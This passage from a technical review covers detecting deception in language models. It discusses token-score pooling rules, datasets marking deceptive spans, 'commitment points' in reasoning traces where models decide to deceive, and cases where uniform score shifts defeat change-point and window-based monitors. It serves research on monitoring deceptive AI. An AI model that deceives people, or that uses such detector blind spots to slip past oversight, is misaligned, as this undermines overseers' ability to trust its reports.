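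The choice of pooling rule could matter a great deal in a particular application, even though Natarajan and colleagues found that token choice explained just 0.6% of the variation. They measured its average effect across many probes and test sets, and that average could be small if a rule helps with one format and hurts with another.

### Datasets with marked passages

No 2026 dataset appears to provide human-marked deceptive spans in models' own answers. Zhang and colleagues' synthetic dialogues come close, but Gemini 3.8 Flash both wrote them from 12 templates and marked the deceptive spans.

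The largest related dataset locates decisions instead of deceptive words. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied reasoning that models wrote in five settings where deception pays, such as selling a used car. They kept the reasoning up to sentence $k$, generated 50 continuations, and calculated the share $\hat p(k)$ that ended in deception. They call a sentence a commitment point if

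$$\hat p(k)-\hat p(k-1)>0.3 .$$

If 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 35 are deceptive after it, the jump is 0.5 and the sentence qualifies. The dataset has about 1.46 million such sentence positions from four models.

Between 16% and 58% of deceptive reasoning traces had a commitment point, depending on the model. In the rest, the tendency to deceive may have built up gradually or been present from the start. A change-point method would have no sharp boundary to find in those traces, even with perfect scores. When human checkers chose a sentence where the decision became clear, their majority choice matched the automatic one 96.8% of the time, but in 34.2% of individual responses, the checker said that no decision was clear yet.

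The labels don't always establish intent. In a maze task, any move the guide recommends off the shortest path is labeled deceptive. The guide has an incentive to prolong the route, but a weak model could also recommend such a move by mistake.

Other datasets have human-marked spans for related problems. In *HotelCheckSpan*, Schmidtova, Dusek and Mahamood (2026) provide summaries of hotel descriptions with spans marked as incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. They found that agreement on whole examples can hide disagreement on the spans. *MisSpans* (2026) marks false spans within sentences of real and fake news stories. Both datasets could help test whether a detector finds misleading wording, but neither shows what a model believed.

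### When an average is the better statistic

The best pooling rule depends on whether deception raises every score in an answer or only a few neighbouring ones. The table gives the shift needed for 80% power in a 2,000-token answer, assuming independent, normally distributed scores and a false-positive rate of 1% per answer.

| Rule | Ten adjacent tokens raised | Every token raised |
|---|---|---|
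| Mean | 14 | 0.07 |
| Maximum | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Best ten-token window | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Scan over all lengths | 1.8 | 0.13 |

As the raised passage covers more of the answer, the mean goes from performing worst to performing best. It overtakes the full scan when the passage covers roughly a third of the answer, whatever the size of the shift.

Methods that compare one part of an answer with another fail completely when deception shifts the scores uniformly across the answer. A change-point test finds no change, and the shift cancels out in a scan that compares the inside of a window with the outside. Claims about location also become unreliable, because a deceptive state would raise the scores of sound tokens too. A threshold for the answer's average score stays valid if it was set on honest answers from comparable situations.

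The more serious problem is variation that affects all of an answer's scores together. Suppose the average scores of honest answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 because of topic or wording, and deception raises every score by 0.5. The mean would almost always detect deception in a 200-token answer if that variation were absent, but with it the mean detects 24% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate, and 25% if the answers are ten times as long. Comparing an answer with honest answers to similar prompts would remove some of the shared variation.

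For agents, a reasonable compromise would be to average the scores within each turn and take the highest turn average, using a threshold set on complete honest transcripts. This would suit deception that affects a whole report, because the other turns would not dilute the report's score. It could direct a reader to the misleading report, but not to a particular sentence in it.
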